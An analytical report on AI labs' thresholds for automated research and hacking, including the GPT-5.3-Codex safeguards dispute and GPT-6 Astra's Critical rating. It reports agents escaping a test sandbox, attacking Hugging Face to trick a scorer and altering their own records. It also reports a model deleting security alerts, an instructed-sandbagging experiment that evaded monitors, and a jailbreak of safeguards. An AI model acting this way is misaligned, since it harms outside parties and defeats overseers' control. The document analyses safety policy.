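Some current thresholds for automated AI research describe what a model can do, and others describe what has happened to the pace of research. OpenAI calls these leading and lagging indicators. Economists use the same terms for measures such as building permit applications, which tend to fall before a recession, and unemployment, which keeps rising after one has begun.

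The table gives Google's two levels as they stood in version 3.0 of its framework, from September 2025.

| Threshold | Condition | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024 | Effect |
| OpenAI, Critical (leading) | A research-scientist agent with superhuman ability | Skill |
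| OpenAI, Critical (lagging) | A generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this lasts for several months | Effect |
| Google, acceleration | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Effect |
| Google, automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost | Skill |
| Anthropic, first route | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, within a factor of five of the cost | Skill |
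| Anthropic, second route | AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further | Effect |

None of these conditions includes a coding score, and even those based on skill cover a whole job or a whole team. The first route in Anthropic's test is also far more demanding than the old AI R&D-4 threshold. A model that could do everything a new remote employee does would have crossed that 2025 threshold, but it would not cross the current one unless it could also replace the senior staff.

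Measuring the pace of a company's research avoids several problems with tests. A model cannot speed up research by memorising benchmark answers, and a measure of pace has no maximum score. The measure also accounts for the bottlenecks described by Amdahl's law, since any work that AI cannot do will limit the pace. But pace is hard to define, and Anthropic's second route shows how much the details of the definition matter.

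Anthropic defines a doubled rate as "as much progress in one year as one would see in two years at ...". In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Over two normal years it would grow 81-fold, so the rate of progress has doubled if effective scale grows 81-fold in one year.

Doubling the normal pace of ninefold yearly growth means growing 81-fold in a year (9 × 9), because this kind of growth multiplies. Eighteenfold growth would be only about 1.3 times the normal pace (log 18 / log 9). AI research tools mainly affect algorithms, and if computing power still grows threefold, algorithms have to improve 27-fold (81 / 3) in the year. They normally improve threefold, and 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast as normal for overall progress to be twice as fast.

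Anthropic adds that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not necessarily produce twice the progress. The doubled rate of progress must exceed both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the change, rather than more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.

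Under the July 2026 policy update, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only kept AI research going at its usual pace. This holds even if research would otherwise have slowed to half that pace as easy discoveries ran out, which means the tools made progress twice as fast as it would have been without them. Anthropic wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is a reason to expect progress to stay steady.

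That answer is reasonable if the concern is sudden acceleration, but it is less reassuring about sabotage, because the company in this example already depends on AI for half of its progress and its staff may understand less of the work. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems has to cover that danger. Anthropic acknowledges that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and revised the definition in both April and July 2026.

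### How late is a lagging indicator?

The main objection to measuring an effect is that the danger may have arrived by the time anyone can see it. OpenAI's lagging indicator gives a rough idea of the delay. Its example is a step as large as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model, completed in four weeks, a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024. This pace must last "several months". If that means three, OpenAI would complete about three such steps, or 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace, before the indicator confirmed a crossing. It would then have to halt development, but it would already have the models those months produced.

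Anthropic's lower threshold for acceleration reduces the delay but makes the acceleration harder to detect. In its example, effective scale grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three months at the normal pace and by a factor of 3 at double the pace. After six months the factors are 3 and 9. Developers cannot read effective scale directly from test results, so a difference that is obvious after a year could easily look like noise after three months.

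*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, argues that a fivefold speed-up is far too permissive a threshold, and points to Anthropic's twofold one. It also objects that OpenAI neither defines a "generational improvement" measurably nor specifies how many months are enough. The critique adds that in the GPT-5.5 system card, self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator. In the Astra card too, outside organisations tested biology and hacking skills, but all five self-improvement tests are OpenAI's own.

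A model's effect on the pace of research also depends on how its developer uses it. Suppose a company builds a model that could triple the pace of research but, for safety reasons, lets only a few employees use it. The company's research barely speeds up, so the model doesn't cross an effect-based threshold. If a rival steals the weights and uses the model without restriction, the rival's research accelerates instead. The model's potential effect in other hands therefore matters more than its effect so far at the company when deciding how well to protect the weights.

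Developers have partly answered these objections by making either kind of evidence sufficient. OpenAI's Critical level has a leading indicator, and Anthropic's second route applies if the company observes *or expects* a doubling. Both leave a lot to judgement. The tests that might justify expecting a doubling are often saturated, and it is unclear what evidence, other than the acceleration itself, would show that a research agent is superhuman.

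Another part of Anthropic's policy avoids the measurement problem by requiring the company's risk reports to cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This obligation depends on the company's own decision about how to use the model, so it can apply from the first day. It requires disclosure and analysis but does not by itself add protection.

### Can a coding test support a threshold?

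Returning to coding tests would give earlier warnings, but it would require a measure that stays useful as models improve. The most promising candidate is METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In 2025 METR found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The time horizon has no fixed maximum, unlike a percentage score, but testers must keep producing longer tasks to measure it.

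The critique of OpenAI's red line proposes halting when METR's time horizon passes two months, with an independent body doing the evaluation. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, roughly 40 times the eight hours at the top of Anthropic's old checkpoint, or 5.4 doublings. Going from one trigger to the other would take about three years at METR's rate of seven months per doubling, or about two years at AISI's rate of 4.7 months for hacking tasks. Both triggers use the same scale, but the scale does not show which is closer to the point at which research accelerates.

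The 50 percent success rate also matters. A model that finishes half of its two-month projects could be very valuable to a research team that can check the results easily, but it would be much less useful if failures took weeks to discover.

Benchmarks with a maximum score have held up less well. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real problems reported in open-source Python projects, was for a time the standard measure of coding agents. According to a September 2026 page by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, OpenAI said in February that the benchmark had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure inflates scores and faulty tests lower them, so a trigger based on this benchmark could have produced both false alarms and misses.

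Replacement benchmarks test for more than working code. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change by whether the project's maintainer would accept it. In Anthropic's comparison the following month, its Claude Fable 5.2 model scored highest, at 49.1 percent. The benchmark is closer to real engineering, where code also has to be readable and fit the rest of the project, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes a research team from a group of good programmers.

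Sandbagging could undermine a coding test too. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on Monorepo-Bench and hide it. A monitor given only the model's written reasoning caught none of these attempts, and a version of the monitor that OpenAI uses in practice, which was also given the model's actions, caught 2.1 percent. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did not underperform on this benchmark even when instructed to. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it hides its coding ability in normal tests. But if a future model did so, OpenAI concludes it would probably be unable to reliably detect it, and a low coding score would no longer be good evidence that a model is safe.

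### What developers have decided about recent models

OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex was below the High level for self-improvement, though it treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. For the self-improvement decision, it relied on two internal tests, Monorepo-Bench and OpenAI-Proof Q&A. The second measures whether a model can explain 20 real problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse on OpenAI-Proof Q&A than GPT-5.2-Codex, although it was the better coding agent overall.

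The ruling may well have been correct, but its evidence now looks weaker. By September, OpenAI had replaced both tests. Monorepo-Bench was becoming saturated, and a review found that some OpenAI-Proof Q&A questions were impossible to solve under test conditions. Impossible questions lower every model's score, which makes it easier to conclude that a model is below a threshold.

The tests also measured the model's skills, while the High threshold describes its impact on all of OpenAI's researchers, compared with 2024. The card shortens this threshold to the level of a "performant mid-career research engineer". A direct check would compare how quickly researchers complete projects with and without the model. Such a study would be slow and expensive, but it could reveal an impact that no single test shows, for example if researchers ran many mediocre agents at once.

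The most relevant test in Astra's broader set uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Six of these tasks require the model to find misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for. Astra's score of 78.05 percent corresponds to 32 of the 41. OpenAI considers this a meaningful improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol but still below its alert level for High. With so few bugs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 63 to 88 percent, so if the alert level lies within that range, the result does little to show whether Astra's true performance is below it.

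In other tests, the model has to write efficient code for OpenAI's own hardware, improve existing models with further training, and solve machine-learning competition problems. A fifth test requires it to speed up the training of a small language model on a single processor. Astra also did better than its predecessor on this test, but OpenAI points out that the result does not show that the model can design and run training at the scale of a frontier model. The same objection applies to many coding tests, because they have to be small enough to run often and the work that matters most to AI progress is large, expensive and rare.

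Anthropic reached similar conclusions for most of 2026. In June, it judged that Claude Mythos 5 was well below its human engineers and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. Both findings bear on its policy's two routes, replacement of staff and acceleration. METR's separate tests of the model were consistent with that judgement. In a later card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still described the risk from automated research as low and the model as well below its researchers and engineers.

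Anthropic's November announcement that it had met its automated research threshold does not necessarily contradict these cards, because the pace of progress can double while models remain weaker than the people they help. But the announcement came only five months after the Mythos 5 card, which is little time to build security that could stop an attack by a determined state. An earlier trigger would have given Anthropic more notice.

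### A simple coding trigger, applied to these models

Suppose a policy's only trigger had been the lower end of Anthropic's checkpoint, with safeguards required once a model's time horizon reached two hours. At the time, METR estimated time horizons of about an hour and a half for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and slightly over two hours for GPT-5 that August. The trigger would have fired for GPT-5 and, almost certainly, for every leading model since. The table compares the trigger's results with developers' decisions, on the assumption that the developers were right.

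| Model | Coding trigger | Developer's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Does not fire | Below High in all three OpenAI categories | Correct |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Fires | High in cybersecurity as a precaution, below High in self-improvement | Justified for hacking, needless for research |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Fires | Well below human engineers | Needless for research |
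| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Fires | Critical in cybersecurity, below High in self-improvement | Justified for hacking but gives no sign of the higher level, needless for research |
| Anthropic's models, November 2026 | Fires | Automated research threshold met | Justified, 15 months after the first alert |

OpenAI's decision on o3 was the first under version 2 of its framework, and the coding trigger would have led to the same result only narrowly. If METR's estimate had been half an hour higher, o3 would have set off the trigger as a false alarm.

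For hacking, the trigger would have given about six months' notice before OpenAI first applied its High safeguards. It would not have helped after that, because a single two-hour threshold cannot detect further gains once models have passed it. Detecting Astra's rise to Critical would have required a second, higher threshold on the coding scale or, better, tests of hacking itself. For research, the trigger would have produced more than a year of alerts that developers' own assessments did not support before it produced a correct one.

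Other simple coding triggers would have missed more. A policy that required safeguards only when a model clearly beat its predecessor on Monorepo-Bench would not have required them for GPT-5.3-Codex, even though that model had improved at simulated attacks and sabotage. No coding trigger would reliably warn that a model could help with biological weapons.

Whether 15 months of notice is useful or wasteful depends on what the trigger requires. If the trigger had barred release, as a High autonomy rating did under OpenAI's 2023 rules, it would have kept every leading model since August 2025 off the market until its developer brought the rating down. If it had required developers to start strengthening security, log what their coding agents do, and test directly for hacking, sabotage and research ability, they would have needed to do most of that work anyway. Anthropic's 2024 checkpoint was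 close to this second design, but the company had removed it from its policy by the time its models met the research threshold.

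## What happened when a safeguard was said to need two skills together?

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding agent and the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. The rating started a dispute over whether OpenAI had to guard against misalignment inside the company because of the model's hacking skill alone, or only if the model was also capable of long-range autonomy. Five months later, other OpenAI models broke into another company's systems without human direction, and critics raised the question again.

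### Three tests for one rating

A model can reach OpenAI's written threshold for High by automating either whole attacks or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's tests require three skills together. In the model's system card, OpenAI explains that it studied past incidents in which hackers did severe harm by either route. Every incident had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, carrying an attack through from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. OpenAI chose one test for each skill and required a model to do well on all three.

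| Test | Skill | Task | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional capture-the-flag | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Break into a program or system to retrieve a hidden string | About the same | About the same |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | Attack web applications with real flaws, without seeing their source code | 87% | 90% |
| Cyber Range | Whole operations | Plan and complete an attack on a simulated network | 53% | 80% |

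Capture-the-flag problems measure isolated skills, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders who might notice and disrupt an attack. Because of these gaps, OpenAI considers strong results on all three tests necessary for High capability but not sufficient to prove it.

OpenAI judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be below the High threshold in November 2025, but predicted that a model would soon cross it. Its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex, was not consistent enough to reach it. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability, but treated it as High because it could no longer rule that out.

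The decision may have been very close. OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's challenges three times each, so the rise from 87 to 90 percent is about three more successes in 102 attempts, which chance could easily produce. If CVE-Bench was the test that kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High, as its pairing with consistency suggests, the pass mark lay between those two scores. Under an "all three" rule, a small change in a model's weakest result can decide the outcome. The larger change was on the Cyber Range, where GPT-5.3-Codex completed four more of the 15 attacks, though OpenAI counted an attack as complete if any one of 16 attempts succeeded.

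Outside testing gave mixed results. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded at 86 percent of network attack challenges, compared with 68 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex and 100 percent for the general-purpose GPT-5.2 Thinking. At finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, it scored 72 percent, below the older models' 75 and 80 percent. The comparison is rough because Irregular ran the older models with different supporting software. Still, a rule that required only one strong result might have flagged GPT-5.2 Thinking first.

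Some consequences of the rating were uncontroversial. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations, and required frequent users of its riskier functions to verify their identity. Fortune (2026) reported that the company also held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers run the model automatically at scale. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute still found a way around the safeguards. In about ten hours, they wrote a single message that worked on 78 percent of a set of forbidden requests, with up to 200 tries per request.

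### Two readings of one table row

The dispute concerned a different obligation, to guard against the model itself. For each capability level, a table in OpenAI's framework lists the risk in one column and the safeguards in another. The risk column for High cybersecurity describes models that could get past sandboxes or monitoring and so undermine OpenAI's control over every other risk. It attaches the condition "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" to this danger. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy.

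Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, five days after the model's release, that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The group took the safeguards column as written and argued that a High cyber rating alone triggered the obligation, which OpenAI did not appear to have met. SB 53 had been in force only since January, and penalties could run into millions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it had already called its wording ambiguous and explained that it meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy.

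Four passages in the framework bear on the question.

| Passage | Content | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Risk column, High cybersecurity | The danger to OpenAI's own controls arises together with long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Safeguards column, same row | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment | Midas Project's |
| Research category for long-range autonomy | A possible misalignment report if the model is also High in any tracked category | OpenAI's, weakly |
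| Appendix on misaligned models | Lack of autonomy is one way to show that the risk is low enough | Midas Project's |

The best argument for OpenAI's reading is that a safeguard exists to reduce a particular risk. OpenAI heads the last column "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and its procedure is to identify how a risk could arise in a deployment and then choose safeguards to match. If the risk requires autonomy and the model has none, there is no such risk to reduce. The research category also supports this reading, but only weakly. If a High cyber rating always required misalignment safeguards, then for hacking, at least, OpenAI would not have needed to add that autonomy might require a report on those safeguards. The entry would still matter for biology and self-improvement, though.

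The ambiguity was also apparent when version 2 of the Preparedness Framework came out in 2025, so OpenAI didn't invent it later. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from that time, concluded that a High cyber rating would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards, but added in a note that the safeguards might apply only to models that also have long-range autonomy.

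The first argument for the Midas Project's reading is based on where the conditions appear. In the safeguards column, OpenAI limited the obligation to large-scale internal deployment, and it could have added autonomy there if it had wanted a second limit.

The appendix provides a better argument. It lists five claims a developer could use to show that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. One is that the model cannot act autonomously, and OpenAI suggests tests of long-range autonomy as evidence. If a model without autonomy were exempt from the start, a developer would hardly ever need to make this claim. The passage makes more sense if a High cyber rating creates the obligation and proof that the model lacks autonomy is one way to meet it.

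The Midas Project has the stronger case on the wording, though not a conclusive one. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, went further and said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That matters under either reading, because a law that enforces developers' own rules gives the public little protection if a developer can interpret an ambiguous rule in its own favour after a model has triggered it. OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in later versions, but it was still using version 2 when it rated GPT-6 Astra Critical.

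### A condition without a test

Even on OpenAI's reading, someone had to establish that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this ability. It relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work, and on the judgement of its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

OpenAI applied a different standard of proof to each skill. It treated the model as High for hacking because it could not rule the capability out, but as below the required level for autonomy because it had no evidence of the capability. If OpenAI had used the hacking standard for both, the safeguards would probably have applied even under its own reading of the policy.

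The evidence on autonomy was mixed. In the cyber section of the same card, OpenAI wrote that the model's progress through long attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after tens of hours of analysis. During one simulated attack, the model found an unplanned weakness in the test's logging system and used it to delete the security alerts it had set off. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, less capable model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

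OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding because it covers every step of a severe attack, including any social engineering. GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of Irregular's problems on planning multi-stage attacks, and it failed the simulated attack that depended most on evading detection. The model may well have fallen short of the definition, but these results do not rule out the ability.

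For five months, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of models such as GPT-5.3-Codex, but only after the fact. By its own account, this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way that an adequate safeguards report would require. Whether OpenAI had committed the alleged breach therefore depended mainly on whether the obligation applied.

The Midas Project's reading risks false positives. If the model lacked autonomy, OpenAI would have had to restrict the model's permissions or check its actions in real time for little benefit, which could slow the company's research. OpenAI's reading risks false negatives, because if the substitute tests missed a model's autonomy, that model would work inside the company without those protections. If such a miss is 50 times as bad as needless safeguards, even a 2 percent chance of the hazard justifies the safeguards. OpenAI could answer that the hazard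 also requires the model to have a tendency to misbehave, and that its monitoring suggested this tendency was low. Apollo Research, which tested the model for deception, similarly found that it took covert actions, but rarely.

A threshold that requires both skills could describe this danger accurately, since a misaligned model with hacking skill but no autonomy could do much less harm. But the developer needs a test for each skill and a rule for when one of those tests doesn't exist. The appendix's approach would have supplied that rule, because it applies the safeguards by default and lets the developer meet the requirement by showing that the model lacks autonomy.

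### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype it never intended to release. The tests ran in an isolated environment, with some safeguards off so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Copies of the models, running as agents, exploited previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's internal software and reached the internet. Between July 11 and 13, helped by login credentials they had found online, they broke into parts of the systems that run Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The prototype was responsible for most of these actions. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

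The evaluation organisations METR and Redwood Research examined about 1,300 agent transcripts and found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the hacking test's automatic scorer worked, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Early reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended, and attacked so that they could trick the scorer into accepting them. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some also altered the records of their own actions.

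OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop this. After an alert on June 27, staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the message board, but on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. Staff took the service offline and blocked the flaws they had found, and testing resumed two days later. OpenAI did not connect its models to the Hugging Face attack until July 20, a week after the attack ended.

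The agents met every condition in the earlier fault tree for a model that acts alone. They pursued a goal their developer had not intended, worked for days without direction, escaped effective oversight, and obtained access for themselves. They were only trying to pass a test, which suggests that a misaligned goal needn't be ambitious to cause harm.

Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, directly linked the attack to what happened in February. In Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026), he argued that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI's technical report supports his point about autonomy, advising organisations to stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need "continuous human direction".

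The incident doesn't prove that the Midas Project was right about GPT-5.3-Codex, which was not one of the two models involved. OpenAI had trained the prototype specifically to be persistent and to work with other agents, so its autonomy is poor evidence of how autonomous a coding model from five months earlier was.

It is also unclear whether the Midas Project's reading would have prevented the attack. The obligation covers large-scale internal deployment, and only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the prototype. It is debatable whether a test with more than a thousand agents counts as large-scale. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe, but it had deliberately left them out of these tests. The kind of real-time monitoring at issue in February could have helped if it had covered test runs as well as everyday use, but the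 disputed row did not clearly require that.

### Had a model reached Critical?

Critics also argued that the models had crossed OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, Critical, which requires a halt to development. Calvin said the prototype looked "awfully like" a Critical model. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if it wasn't one, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI didn't answer when asked directly in July, and said it was conducting a review.

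Johnston believed that, on a plain reading, the models had crossed the Critical threshold. He conceded that one route to Critical requires exploits "of all severity levels", and that the flaws the models used might not have been severe enough. The other route, new attack strategies against hardened targets, is closer to what happened. OpenAI wrote in its August report that autonomous agents had successfully attacked "hardened production environments".

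Deciding which system the threshold should apply to is harder. OpenAI defines Critical by what "a model" can do, but hundreds of agents shared discoveries and credentials in this attack, and a single agent might have failed. The group is the better unit for assessing danger, because an attacker could also run hundreds of copies. A developer that tests one copy at a time could miss a capability that appears only when copies cooperate.

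OpenAI stopped training and using the prototype and models derived from it on July 25, after an attack on another company. Under the framework, a Critical rating would have required a similar halt when OpenAI recognised the capability, without waiting for an attack.

### California's response

The Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53's duty to report serious incidents. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. OpenAI disclosed its role voluntarily. In August it called for strengthening the law, which it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors.

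In February, the California Attorney General's Office declined to confirm or deny any investigation of the GPT-5.3-Codex release. After the July attack, it announced a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September, according to its press release *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). It sued OpenAI in mid-November. The suit also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations, according to Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026).

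The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state still has to prove these allegations.

The complaint's caption cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53, although an unfair competition claim in California can rest on breaches of other laws. A nuisance claim depends on the danger OpenAI created for the public, so a court could decide it without ruling on whether the February safeguards required one skill or two.

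## What happened when one skill triggered controls?

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. This one skill led to new controls on the model's development and release, and later tests supported the rating. Two companies had taken similar precautions over biology in 2025, and it is still unclear whether their models had the ability in question. Hacking skill also led to restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026, although no threshold in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy covers hacking.

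### The biology classifications of 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, but it could no longer rule that out as it had for earlier models. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) recounts that OpenAI set out its preparations for High capability in biology that June. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks, as having High capability. It had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the decision precautionary.

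Later evidence has not settled whether either model had the capability. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported that it was still hard to be confident whether a model passes the company's threshold for known weapons. Mythos Preview could give specific, actionable information and might save even experts substantial time, so Anthropic kept strong protections in place. Opus 4 was far less capable, so it was less likely to have crossed the threshold and may well have been a false positive. The precaution could still have been right on the evidence available at the time.

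It may never become clear whether a model classified as a precaution had actually crossed the threshold. Anthropic notes that once it has the safeguards for a threshold in place, it may analyse in less detail whether a model has crossed it, because its overall assessment of risk depends less on the result. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but it means that a precautionary classification removes much of the reason to find out whether it was correct. If it was a false positive, the developer and its users continue to bear the burden of unneeded safeguards, with no event to expose the mistake in the way that an attack could reveal a false negative.

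### The evidence on GPT-6 Astra

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments. GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model on sale, was rated only High. OpenAI confirmed Astra's Critical rating on September 1 and released the model on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

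The tests showed a large gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran the first two in the table, and Irregular ran the others.

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how a program functions without its source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software resembling parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
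| CyScenarioBench | Plan and carry out long attacks | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a public benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, but the result was less useful because Astra relied partly on memory. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then used a different published flaw it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

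The strongest evidence came from trials on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts could step in for safety but could not suggest ideas or steer the work. After 29 hours, Astra had an attack that broke out of a browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. On an operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

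Even so, a strict reader could have questioned the rating in September. The first route to Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened, critical systems, and OpenAI's trials covered one browser and one operating system. Irregular found that Astra could attack browsers, phones and cloud databases through unknown flaws, but saw no success against fully hardened targets. Its report, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, puts the model's success rate at 63 percent on easy FrontierCyber challenges and 39 percent on hard ones. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier. Given the doubt, OpenAI chose the higher rating, although a lower one would have spared it work and delay.

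### How far development stopped

A Critical rating obliges OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, which Fortune (2026) described as a commitment to pause development. On August 7, OpenAI paused only the internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls, so development slowed but did not stop completely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that some training and testing of Astra met the new standard, while a significant number of workloads were still on hold.

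OpenAI can defend this on the wording. The halt applies once a model *reaches* Critical, and OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra had done so until September 1. It ends once the company has *specified* the safeguards, which it can do well before they work everywhere. On that reading, the halt might have lasted no time, because most of the safeguards existed before the formal rating.

A halt that waits for confirmation gives no protection during the weeks of testing, when staff are already running a possibly Critical model. In February, OpenAI had treated "cannot rule out" as enough to apply its High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. If the same standard of proof applied to Astra, the halt should have begun on August 7. On August 18, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the preceding weeks defining stronger security requirements and had started to implement them, so it probably defined at least some of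 them while work on Astra continued. OpenAI did not explain in any of its announcements from August 7 to September 1 which standard of proof starts a halt.

The most widely reported step was OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI took this and several other steps in the weeks after its models attacked Hugging Face, so either the attack or the threshold could have prompted them.

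| Step | Date | OpenAI's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then readmitted work case by case | Immediately after the attack | The attack |
| Paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks | After the attack | The attack and Astra's possible rating (August account); the attack (September account) |
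| Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls | August 7 | Astra's possible rating |
| Extended monitoring to all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | August 7 | Astra's possible rating |
| Required the strictest isolation for Astra and all cyber work | By August 18 | Astra's possible rating |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | The attack and Astra's possible rating |

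The dates suggest that the threshold did not trigger the two-week pause. On August 18, OpenAI described the pause as already finished. If so, it must have begun by August 4, three days before the Astra announcement. According to Fortune, OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but in September it said that the pause came after the attack and was meant to harden the training infrastructure. The pause is therefore poor evidence that capability thresholds can stop a company's training. The threshold itself led to stricter isolation, wider monitoring and the suspension of work that did not comply.

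The monitoring starts with detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated investigators. These examine the model's written reasoning and actions for behavior such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. The system pages staff if it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

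OpenAI said its framework required safeguards on Astra inside the company because of the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously". In the February dispute, OpenAI had argued that safeguards against misalignment applied only when a model had both. Astra plainly had both, so the company could apply the safeguards without settling which reading of the framework was right.

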